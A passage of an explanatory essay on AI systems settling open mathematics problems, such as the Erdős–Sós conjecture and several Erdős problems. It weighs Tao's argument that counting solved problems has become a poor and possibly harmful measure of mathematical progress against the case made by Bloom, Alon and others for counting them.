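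One of the five that Astra settled was the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture says that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, for any k up to n. Astra's proof lists the vertices in every possible order and counts how often the first vertex shares an edge with a later one. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with k vertices is missing, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

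2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges must therefore contain every such tree. Counting something in two ways is a standard method, but specialists had failed to find this proof for more than 60 years.

"Within reach" can mean that a proof needs only existing methods, or that experts could realistically have been expected to find it. In the second sense, the AlphaEvolve team's judgement doesn't apply to all generate-and-verify systems, because Astra, working with Lean and a fixed verifier, settled problems that Bloom had chosen in advance because they seemed difficult.

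If "within reach" means that existing methods were enough, the judgement that these results were within reach has held up better. The solutions to problems 74 and 126 and the proof of Erdős–Sós are elementary. The disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, uses linear algebra. Problem 571, which concerns whether certain graphs exist for every rational growth rate in a given range, may be an exception. Bloom considers Astra's proof of it the hardest of the five and says it will take time to understand the proof and how it relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

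A method's usefulness on other problems is better evidence of its originality than how surprising it looks. In spring 2026, Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists. Mathematicians then used the same method to settle other conjectures, as *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes.

None of this yet shows that such systems can build theories that whole fields depend on. Daniel Litt, who wrote about the unit distance problem with eight co-authors, notes that many mathematicians in his field work on long research programmes rather than separate problems. In May, he thought AI had had little effect there, but he didn't expect that to last.

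### Is a solved problem progress?

Tao has argued that even producing many original solutions could be the wrong goal. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people but aren't the destination. Failed attempts and partial results can teach more than the final answer, so a machine that reaches the answer too quickly may prevent useful ideas from emerging. He said that optimising for solved problems alone is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics".

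In his August essay, Tao explains why this wasn't a concern before. A person who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, taught it to others and connected it with existing theory, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of overall progress. AI can produce a solution without the rest. Tao wants a result to pass through five stages: someone solves the problem, verifies the solution, explains it clearly, gets other mathematicians to absorb it, and works it into the standard theory. If AI speeds up mainly the early stages, results will pile up before they reach the later ones.

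In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) considers two definitions from an unpublished paper better mathematics than the famous conjecture he later proved with the help of one of them. That paper's main theorem was easy once he had the right definitions. On a benchmark that counts solved problems, he would get credit for proving the conjecture but not for the definitions.

There is also a good case for counting solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field. Noga Alon calls the unit distance disproof an outstanding achievement because the model succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. A solution can also stop people from wasting effort. Bloom thinks most work on the unit distance problem had gone into trying to prove a false conjecture.

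An answer can lead to understanding even if it comes without an explanation. The Jacobian counterexample came as a bare formula, and within four days mathematicians had generalised it and explained the geometry behind it, which suggests that a quick answer doesn't necessarily end exploration. But that formula fits on three lines, while OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once, and few are likely to get the same attention.

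Tao is therefore right that the number of solved problems has become a poor measure of progress, but the evidence that the solutions themselves do harm is much weaker. One way to test his concern is to count, in a few years, how many of the 372 families people have explained, taught or used to prove something else.
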